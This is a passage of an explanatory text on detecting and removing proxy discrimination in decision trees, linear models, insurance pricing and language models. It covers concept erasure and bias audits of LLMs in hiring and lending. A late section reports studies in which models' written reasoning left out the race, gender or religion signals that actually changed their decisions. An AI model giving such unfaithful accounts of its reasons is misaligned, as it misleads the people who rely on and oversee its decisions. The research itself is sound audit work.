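5. It searches the new program again, and repeats the process until no unacceptable witness is left.

With ε at 0.6 and δ at 0.1, the witness in the masked retailer is the question about vitamins or lotion, which has an association of 1 with pregnancy and an influence of 0.5. Accuracy here means agreement with the shop's current decisions. Fixing one of the two branches at "send" would preserve 75% of those decisions, but the answer to the question would still matter for half of customers, so its influence would fall only to 0.25, still above δ. The algorithm therefore has to replace the question itself. If it fixes the answer at "yes", the shop advertises to everyone with high engagement, pregnant or not, and half of the decisions stay the same. Fixing the answer at "no"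 would also preserve half, but every advertisement would go to someone who never looks at it. Both repairs have the same accuracy, so the operator needs a better measure of usefulness to choose between them.

With δ at 0.3, the algorithm would choose the replacement that reduces utility less, which sets one branch to a constant. The shop might then advertise to all of its pregnant customers and half of the others. The question would still match pregnancy perfectly, and the repair would have created a new gap between the groups. The association between the new decisions and pregnancy would be about 0.21, too low for the software to report.

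Datta and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes, and that the finished program contains no proxy use that people reject at the chosen thresholds. Step 4 always has at least one option, because replacing the whole witness with a constant removes its association with everything. Each replacement also makes the program smaller, so the repairs must end. The theorem does not limit the loss of accuracy. In the worst case, the finished program is a single constant that gives everyone the same decision. People may also have to judge new witnesses, because a repair can change the association and influence of other parts.

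The operator doesn't need to know how the model was trained. But the guarantee has the same gaps as the search for witnesses, so a model can pass with many weak proxies even if together they change a large share of decisions.

The 2018 search by Yeom and colleagues can find a proxy spread over fractions of many terms in a linear model, but it does not remove the proxy. An operator could do that by reducing the weights of those terms. For the shop that scored customers on toiletries and supplements, subtracting the proxy leaves only half of the toiletries term. The score's association with pregnancy falls from 0.64 to 0.20, and the new score's squared correlation with the old one is still 0.8.

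### A repaired loan model

In their paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues repaired the decision tree they had trained on the Adult data to make loan decisions. They had left gender out of the training data, but the first test in the tree used the "relationship" column, and they expected reviewers to find this inappropriate. They wrote that the ideal solution would be to remove the indications of gender from the column, which a bank could do by merging "husband" and "wife" into "spouse". They used the repair algorithm instead, to demonstrate it.

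No part of the repaired tree exceeded the thresholds, and most of the tree was unchanged, including the relationship test. The algorithm had replaced a test of education further down one of the branches, which greatly reduced the relationship test's influence on the decisions. The association between gender and the decisions as a whole also fell.

This result meets the definition but might not satisfy the reviewers, who would have objected to the relationship test. The algorithm kept that test and discarded a test of education, which seems more relevant to income. A bank that wanted to remove the relationship test could allow the algorithm to replace only the witness and its parts, but this would probably reduce accuracy more.

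### What a repair costs

Datta and colleagues measured how much repair changed a model's predictions. As the proxy, they used the tree for alcohol consumption that they had inserted into trees for students' grades. They set both thresholds at 0.01, repaired only this proxy, and counted how often the repaired and unrepaired models agreed. Agreement fell linearly as the proxy's influence rose.

A simple case suggests why. Suppose a yes-or-no proxy is "yes" for half of the students and determines the prediction for 40% of both the "yes" and "no" groups. Swapping in a random student's value changes the proxy half the time and the prediction 20% of the time, so the influence is 0.2. Replacing the proxy with a constant also changes its value for half of the students, and so changes 20% of the predictions.

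The experiment measured agreement with a model that contained an artificial proxy, not accuracy in predicting grades. If the inserted tree had made the predictions worse, removing it would have improved them. The algorithm could make some repairs without loss by replacing useless branches that the training software had left in the trees. Repair can also improve accuracy on new data, because a simpler model is less likely to have learned accidental patterns.

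### Dropping features

Dropping a feature is the simplest intervention before training, and it doesn't require inspecting the model. It guarantees only that the new model doesn't receive that feature. The new model may contain a different proxy, as the trees trained without the relationship column showed.

An operator can keep removing features until the remaining data no longer predicts the protected attribute. In their experiments with biased labels, Ceccon and colleagues removed features until a classifier could guess the attribute no better than chance. The damage from biased labels decreased more in the Adult dataset than in Folktables, where the features had revealed little about race to begin with.

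How much accuracy a model loses when a proxy is removed depends on what other useful information the proxy carries. In Folktables data from California, Sharma found that removing education lowered an income model's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks people) from 0.896 to 0.887. This loss is small, but education was only one of the inputs, and removing every feature that reveals anything about a protected group could leave very little to predict with.

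### Hiding the attribute in the data

Another approach keeps the features but alters their values so that they no longer reveal the protected attribute. For example, an operator can hide sex in a column of heights by replacing each height with the person's rank among people of the same sex. A woman taller than 90% of women then gets the same value as a man taller than 90% of men. The operator has to know a new person's sex to process their height this way. Altering one column at a time can also miss columns that reveal the attribute only in combination. Other methods convert all the features into a new set, and some researchers try to erase a concept from the internal values of a neural network.

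If the altered inputs together reveal nothing about the attribute, no model trained on them can produce outputs associated with it. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that a 2015 method by Feldman and colleagues provides this guarantee, but argue that the method is stricter than necessary, because a model can receive data that reveal a protected fact without using them to infer it.

Removing a proxy can greatly reduce accuracy when the protected attribute is closely connected with something relevant. In the earlier sickle-cell example, 5% of the population carries the gene variant, and all the carriers belong to one racial group. To hide race in the test results, an operator must report the same share of carriers in both groups. Whatever share the operator chooses, at least 5% of the population will get a wrong result, so the test will be no more accurate than reporting that nobody carries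 the variant.

### Penalising predictions that reveal the attribute

An operator can also add a penalty to the training objective, which normally measures only prediction error. The penalty can measure another quantity, such as how accurately the protected attribute can be predicted from the model's outputs. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict the attribute from the first model's outputs, and the first model's training penalises accurate predictions by the second. The operator needs the protected attribute in the training data but not when making decisions.

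In the lotion example, a model given only the purchases predicts a gap of 0.64 between pregnant customers and the others, with an average squared error of 0.09 plus the noise. If the operator adds a penalty equal to the square of the gap, the best model has a gap of 0.18, but its error rises to 0.17. A stronger penalty would bring the gap closer to zero and the error closer to 0.25, which is the error of a model that doesn't use lotion purchases.

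The penalised model still makes one prediction for customers who bought lotion and another for everyone else. Anyone who saw the predictions could infer pregnancy as accurately as before, and the predictions' association with pregnancy under the 2017 measure would still be 0.36. A penalty on recoverability itself would have to make the two predictions equal.

Datta and colleagues point out that methods which change the training data or the training algorithm aim to limit what the outcomes reveal instead of what the model uses. A penalty on outcomes would not affect the masked retailer, for example, because its decisions already have no association with pregnancy.

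### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that begins by giving the model the protected attribute. The method removes proxy effects and predicts better than a model that cannot use the contentious variables at all. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed essentially the same procedure for insurers and gave it a probabilistic justification.

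Let m(x, z) be the prediction of a model trained with both an ordinary input X and the protected attribute Z. A model that has only X in effect averages this prediction over Z, using the probability of each value of Z given X:

prediction without Z = Σ m(x, z) Pr(Z = z | X = x)

This is where the inference happens, because Pr(Z = z | X = x) is what X reveals about Z. Averaging out the attribute replaces it with a probability that is the same for everyone, usually the share of each group in the whole population:

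averaged prediction = Σ m(x, z) Pr(Z = z)

In the lotion example, a model that takes Z as an input predicts 1 for pregnant customers and 0 for the others, so the averaged prediction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for everyone, whether or not they bought lotion. The gap of 0.64 disappears, but the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 because lotion purchases improved the predictions only through their link with pregnancy.

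Averaging costs less when an input also has an effect of its own. Suppose buying lotion raises a customer's response by 0.5, whether or not she is pregnant:

| Model | Prediction for lotion buyers | Prediction for others | Gap between pregnant customers and others | Squared error, beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds pregnancy | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.09 |
| Averages pregnancy out | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
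| Withholds pregnancy and lotion | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.51 |

Averaging keeps the 0.5 that lotion itself adds and removes the 0.8 from inferring pregnancy. A gap of 0.40 remains because pregnant customers buy more lotion. The averaged predictions still identify who bought lotion, so their association with pregnancy is 0.36. An auditor using the 2017 definition with ε = 0.1 would still report a proxy, though reviewers would have good reason to accept it.

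If the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known, averaging changes nothing. An accurate test for the sickle-cell gene would therefore keep its full weight in a model that predicts the disease. Such a model can still produce very different results for different groups. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed an example of this kind whose prices failed the three most popular criteria for fairness between groups. They called the result puzzling, but it fits the lotion example, because removing an inference about a group is different from giving groups equal results.

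### Averaging in insurance

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented health insurance data, in which women file claims more often than men and most smokers are women.

| | Claims per woman | Claims per man | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 85% |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 30% |

An insurer that ignores gender expects 0.229 claims from each smoker and 0.176 from each non-smoker, so it charges smokers 30% more. Part of this difference arises because most smokers are women, who make more claims. If the insurer instead assumes that women make up 45% of both groups, as they do of all policyholders, it expects 0.200 claims from each smoker and 0.184 from each non-smoker, and the surcharge for smoking falls to 9%.

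The averaged prices would bring in slightly too little money, because they imply about 110.8 claims in total and the policyholders made 112. Lindholm and colleagues identify this kind of bias as a side effect of the method and propose corrections. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) gives one option, which is to average with different group shares, chosen so that the total is correct.

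*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another pricing method, which recalculates the probabilities separately for each level of the permitted inputs. In the paper's example, men are the riskier group, and the price rises with the policyholder's own riskiness until it exceeds even what a man would pay if the insurer used gender. The paper presents this as penalising risky behaviour, but a very risky woman would pay more than she would if the insurer openly used gender.

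Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables, as averaging tries to do. The operator needs each person's protected attribute for training but not for pricing a new policy. It can run the model with each possible value of the attribute and average the results, without needing to inspect the model's inner workings. Lindholm and colleagues recognise that collecting the attribute may conflict with policyholders' privacy. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the case where insurers have only a privacy-protected version of it.

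The method also requires data on people with different values of the protected attribute at each value of the other inputs. To average out sex for someone listed as a husband in the Adult dataset, a model has to predict the income of a woman listed as a husband, and the data contain only one. The stronger the proxy, the fewer such people there are in the data, and the more the averaged prediction depends on guesses about them. With a perfect proxy, there is no way to tell from the data how much of the effect comes from the proxy and how much from the protected attribute.

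### Adjusting a feature instead of dropping it

Sharma's method lets lenders adjust a feature instead of dropping it or using it unchanged. The length of someone's credit history, for example, can reveal that they are old. A lender could cap the number of years, which would hide which applicants are oldest while still separating short histories from long ones. The method learns a more complicated adjustment automatically.

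An adjuster, which can be a neural network or a set of decision trees, uses a person's other features to calculate a correction to add to the revealing feature. Its training minimises the sum of two quantities. The first is the square of the protected group's highest share in any region of the adjusted feature, which is the share that Sharma's detection test compares with a threshold. The second is the average squared correction, multiplied by a weight λ. A smaller λ allows larger corrections. Ordinary training methods need quantities that change smoothly, so Sharma lets each record count partly towards several regions and replaces the highest share with a smooth approximation.

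On synthetic data, every feature that had failed the test passed after adjustment. When the original feature strongly predicted the outcome, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the original's contribution to AUC.

Sharma also tried the method on the education feature that had failed the detection test, at a threshold of 0.28, in the Californian census data. The group it revealed made up about 12% of the people. The results for the neural-network adjuster were:

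| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | AUC gained over dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 |
| With random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Dropped | 0.114 | 0 |

With λ at 0.05, the adjusted feature was much less revealing and kept about three quarters of the original's small contribution. Adding noise reduced accuracy far more and hid less. These results cover one feature in one data set, and the original feature had only narrowly failed the test.

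Sharma does not claim that an adjusted feature complies with discrimination law, and notes that the law has not settled whether lenders may use protected attributes in training this way. The income model could also, in principle, undo the adjustment, because it receives both the adjusted feature and the other features that the adjuster used. If the adjuster added two levels of education to everyone in a certain occupation, a model that received people's occupations could learn to subtract them. It can't subtract random noise, which may partly explain why noise reduced accuracy more. The adjusted feature reveals less when an auditor tests it alone, but the model may still be able to recover much of what the original revealed.

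## Proxies inside neural networks and language models

The 2017 search examines every part of a program in turn, which isn't practical for a neural network. Datta and colleagues pointed out that their small programming language could express a deep network only as a prohibitively large program. They left finding a better abstraction to future work, and expected that people judging complex models would need extra methods to understand the witnesses. A step in a decision tree might test whether a customer bought lotion, but a typical step in a network multiplies thousands of unnamed numbers by thousands of learned weights.

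### Candidates for an intermediate computation

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called activations, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested two small language models for racial bias. One of them, Gemma 2B, has 18 layers, each with 2,048 activations per token.

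The most obvious candidate for an intermediate computation is a neuron, which is one position in the list. But a network can spread a concept over many neurons. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, cite research which found that language models often encode demographic attributes as directions. A direction is a weighted sum of activations, so a neuron is a direction with one non-zero weight. Several directions together form a subspace. A learned feature is usually a direction that a second model finds in a large sample of unlabeled activations. Such features can strongly affect a model's output. For example, when Anthropic activated features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

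Directions in a network's activations depend less than individual neurons on the coordinates used to describe the network. In some parts of a network, one can rotate the activations and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing any output. Each neuron then holds a different mixture of the original activations, but the set of directions stays the same.

The drawback is that there are infinitely many directions. Yeom and colleagues avoided a similar problem in linear models by allowing only fractions of the model's own terms, but a network has no equally natural limit. With 2,048 columns of random noise and 10,000 people, the best weighted sum of those columns would typically have a squared correlation of about 0.2 with any protected attribute. An auditor therefore has to test a direction on people whose data was not used to find it.

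### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually measure association with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the protected attribute from a layer's activations. A probe measures only how well the activations predict the attribute, not the reverse, so it is closer to Tschantz's "capacity" than to the two-way measure from 2017.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it, just as a shop can store a pregnancy score and never use it. A flexible enough probe may also infer something that the network never computes, by combining activations that the network keeps separate.

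To measure influence, an auditor has to change the activations and check whether the output changes. The auditor can remove a direction (ablation) or replace one person's value with another's. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the results of such interventions can differ from those of probes. The researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb, from one layer at a time in BERT, an older language model. This had only a mild effect on BERT's word predictions until layer 8, and the largest effect in layer 11. Previous research had found that probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers.

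Nguyen and Tan used a swap that closely resembles the 2017 measure of influence. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for two applicants, and P picks out the part of the activations that lies in a chosen subspace, the swap replaces h₁ with

h₁ − P h₁ + P h₂

They trained the subspace so that this swap would have the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names in the text. In Gemma's best layer for college admissions, the two swaps gave the same decision up to 85% of the time on test data. At many other places in the network, the match was no better than chance. The applications never stated anyone's race, so this is good evidence that Gemma inferred something from the names and used it. It is weaker evidence that the subspace contains only race, because names also signal sex and the subspace had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the layer.

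### Erasing a concept step by step

Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer read an attribute from them. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", does this in four steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of people whose protected attribute is known, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Subtract the average and "whiten" the activations, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance.
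3. Find the direction in the whitened activations that is correlated with the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute there is at most one, and it points from one group's average to the other's.
4. Calculate each person's component along that direction, convert it back to the original units, and subtract it from their original activations.

As a formula, the edited activations are

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

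where μ is the average, W does the whitening, P keeps only the direction found in step 3, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

For the shop that scored customers on toiletries and supplements, let Z be 1 for pregnant customers and −1 for everyone else, and let S be 1 for big spenders and −1 for small spenders. Suppose one layer of a network has two activations, 2Z + 4S and 2Z − S, and the next layer adds them to get the score 4Z + 3S. A probe that adds 0.1 times the first activation and 0.4 times the second recovers Z exactly. LEACE subtracts 2Z from each activation, leaving 4S and −S, so the score becomes 3S.

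A cruder edit would skip the whitening and remove the direction between the two groups' averages. Here that direction is the sum of the two activations, so the edit would remove the whole score, including the part that depends only on spending.

LEACE edits activations so that both groups have the same average. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activations, so its average output is also the same for both groups. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, such as squared error. They also prove the converse, that the group averages must be equal if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. They show that LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalizes the averages, measured by average squared distance.

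They tried the method on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After they erased gender from BERT's final layer, a linear classifier could guess it no better than chance. The accuracy of a model that predicted professions from the same layer fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the model on the data with gender erased. The guarantee doesn't cover this gap because it compares men and women *within* each profession.

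Later layers can also rebuild an erased concept from the information that remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore describe "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE to every layer in order and fits each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits.

### What erasure leaves behind

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose an activation is 0 for customers who aren't pregnant, and 1 or −1 equally often for those who are. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the activation reveals who is pregnant. The rest of the network isn't linear, so it could recover this information in a similar way.

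Other methods aim to stop non-linear classifiers, as well as linear ones, from recovering the protected attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested five earlier methods, not including LEACE, on gender in biographies and on race in social media posts, where dialect stood in for race. In their main comparisons on BERT, non-linear classifiers could still recover the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance after the best of the five was applied. Their own method brought accuracy close to chance but worsened performance on the main task, by an amount that varied with the data and the model. The loss was smaller for newer language models, which seem to separate gender from profession more cleanly.

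Results like these show that certain classifiers failed, but they don't prove that every classifier would. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all non-linear classifiers without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier non-linear methods as giving only limited guarantees. It proposes training an encoder whose output is independent of the concept, and a decoder that rebuilds the original from that output and the concept. The guarantee depends on achieving both independence and reconstruction.

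*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a further limit that applies even to linear classifiers. The study used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A network had converted each image into a list of numbers that the hospital might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. The protected information was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

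Suppose a score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Erasure makes these averages equal. If the score still differs by 1 between the two diagnoses in both groups, patients with a tube must score 0.77 lower than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube, which makes the tube easy to detect within each diagnosis. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the task and the attribute are associated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis while preserving a linear signal for the task.

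In the X-ray data, an attacker using only the erased numbers did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so a simple audit might have passed the erased numbers. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers' alternative removes differences within each diagnosis and allows the overall difference that the diagnosis explains. It recovered most of the accuracy that a linear diagnostic model had lost with LEACE.

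In hiring, if two groups differ in average qualifications and an edit makes their average scores equal, a linear score that still rises with qualifications must differ for some equally qualified people. An operator therefore has to decide before making the edit whether to compare group averages or equally qualified people. The edit is also guaranteed to remove linear information about group membership only from the sample used to fit it, so some can remain in new data.

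### Names in admissions and hiring

Nguyen and Tan gave Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B invented applications for 20 universities and 40 jobs. Each application had a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or white people, along with the applicant's qualifications. Gemma admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, and LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than white applicants.

To measure bias, the researchers gave the model the same qualifications with a name from each of the four groups and calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They averaged this over many applications and multiplied it by 100, so the score runs from 0 to 50. They then tried written instructions and two edits to the race subspace in Gemma:

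| Change to Gemma | Bias in admissions | Change in acceptance rate (points) | Bias in hiring | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – | 8.6 | – |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 19.6 | −25 | 20.3 | −20 |
| Same instruction, adding that discrimination is illegal | 23.1 | −13 | 20.6 | −36 |
| Average the race subspace over all races | 5.8 | +5 | 5.3 | +2 |
| Remove the race subspace | 2.6 | +8 | 0 | −64 |

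The instructions made the bias worse. Other wordings eliminated it, as did removing the subspace in the hiring task, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Averaging was the most dependable edit, though much of the bias remained. Averaging also reduced LLaMA's bias in admissions by 32%, but the researchers could not reduce its bias in hiring.

Editing the subspace found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but the edits were fragile. When the researchers presented the same kind of application as a bulleted list, averaging the subspace cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. The models were very small even by 2025 standards, so the experiment is better evidence that such edits can fail than of how well they work in models companies would use.

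### Colleges as a proxy for race

Karvonen and Marks tested larger models on real information technology résumés, using names to signal race and gender. With a simple prompt and an instruction against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points despite the same instruction. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's company description did not change this.

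In a second test, they removed names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory a white one. The open models they tested favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can also signal prestige or region, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were inferring race.

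The researchers then edited the activations. They used a separate set of artificial scenarios to calculate the average activations for Black and white people, and for men and women. From the difference between each pair of averages, scaled by how much each activation varied, they obtained a direction *u*. They then moved every person's value along *u* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

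Here v is the original list of activations and ⟨v, u⟩ is its value along *u*. Making this edit for race and gender at every token and in every layer reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and typically below 1 point.

The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, although the data used to make it contained no college affiliations. This is the best evidence in the study that the colleges were acting partly as a proxy for race. It also suggests that edits can carry over to new prompts better than Nguyen and Tan found, perhaps because the models were larger or because the edit covered every layer.

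The side effects were mostly small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee, because the scaling changes the direction and the groups' averages can still differ afterwards. The researchers aimed to equalise decisions rather than remove every trace of race and gender.

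Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found preferences in the same direction, but the applications stated race and gender outright, so the models used them directly rather than through proxies. Across 20 models trained to follow instructions, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than white candidates, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than others. In ten pairs of models that differed only in this later training, the training accounted for most of each effect. By comparison, human employers in earlier experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants.

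A network can also contain a proxy that nobody would label "race". *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction that represents expertise and found that strengthening or weakening it changed how often models hired candidates. Values along this direction that affected hiring differed by race and gender, even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. Such a direction could meet both conditions of the 2017 definition if its association with race or gender were strong enough. Reviewers would find this case hard to judge, because an employer has good reason to consider expertise but not to infer it from a name.

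### Whether stated reasons mention the proxy

A language model's written explanation of a decision may not reveal that race or gender affected it, so internal searches can still be necessary. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations from three commercial models in settings where interview rates differed between groups, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes out its reasoning before answering, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning acknowledged race or gender in none of these cases.

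Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of check for hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, software then creates two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and gives both to the model under test. The method reports a factor if it changes decisions more than chance would explain and the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of cases where the decision changed.

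Across seven models from 2025, the reported factors typically changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All reported gender effects favoured women, and all reported race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

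The search also found factors its designers had not specified. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and 4.4 points more often for formally written applications. Either could act as a proxy for national origin, though the experiment didn't test this.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a factor doesn't establish how the model used it. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and only a test that changes those details can show whether that was true.

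The automated check also has weaknesses. The software that edits applications can change more than the intended factor, and the language model that reads the reasoning agreed with human judges 84% of the time. The check can also miss cases where a model cites a proxy instead of the protected attribute. For example, if a model explained its choice by praising a candidate's alumni network, the check might conclude that the explanation did not mention race, even though the network was the model's proxy for race.

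*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 kinds of bias in the written reasoning and final answers of five models. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6. Biased reasoning is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model's decisions are unbiased.

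### Weaker guarantees than for trees and linear models

Each tool for neural networks resembles part of the earlier methods, but together they don't provide the same assurance.

| | Decision trees | Linear regression | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor searches | Every part of the program | Every combination of fractions of terms | Directions or subspaces found with a chosen method |
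| What a clean result means | No part reaches both thresholds | No component reaches both thresholds | The chosen method found nothing |
| What removal guarantees | No rejected proxy use remains at the chosen thresholds | A new search can confirm that no proxy remains | With LEACE, linear classifiers cannot read the attribute from the edited layer in the fitting sample |

The estimate of influence also depends on how the auditor removes the information. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured its error in predicting text, in bits per byte. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that does more damage to other information. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. An auditor who used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

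A witness from a neural network is also harder to judge than a readable test in a decision tree. When a direction is found using labels for race, its only description is "race". It can show that the model uses something associated with race, but not which line of a résumé supplied the information or what else the direction encodes.

Changing the input can fill part of this gap. Replacing Howard with Georgetown tests the effect of a specific line that a reviewer can understand, and the method works on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. But it tests only the proxies that a person or another language model suggests.
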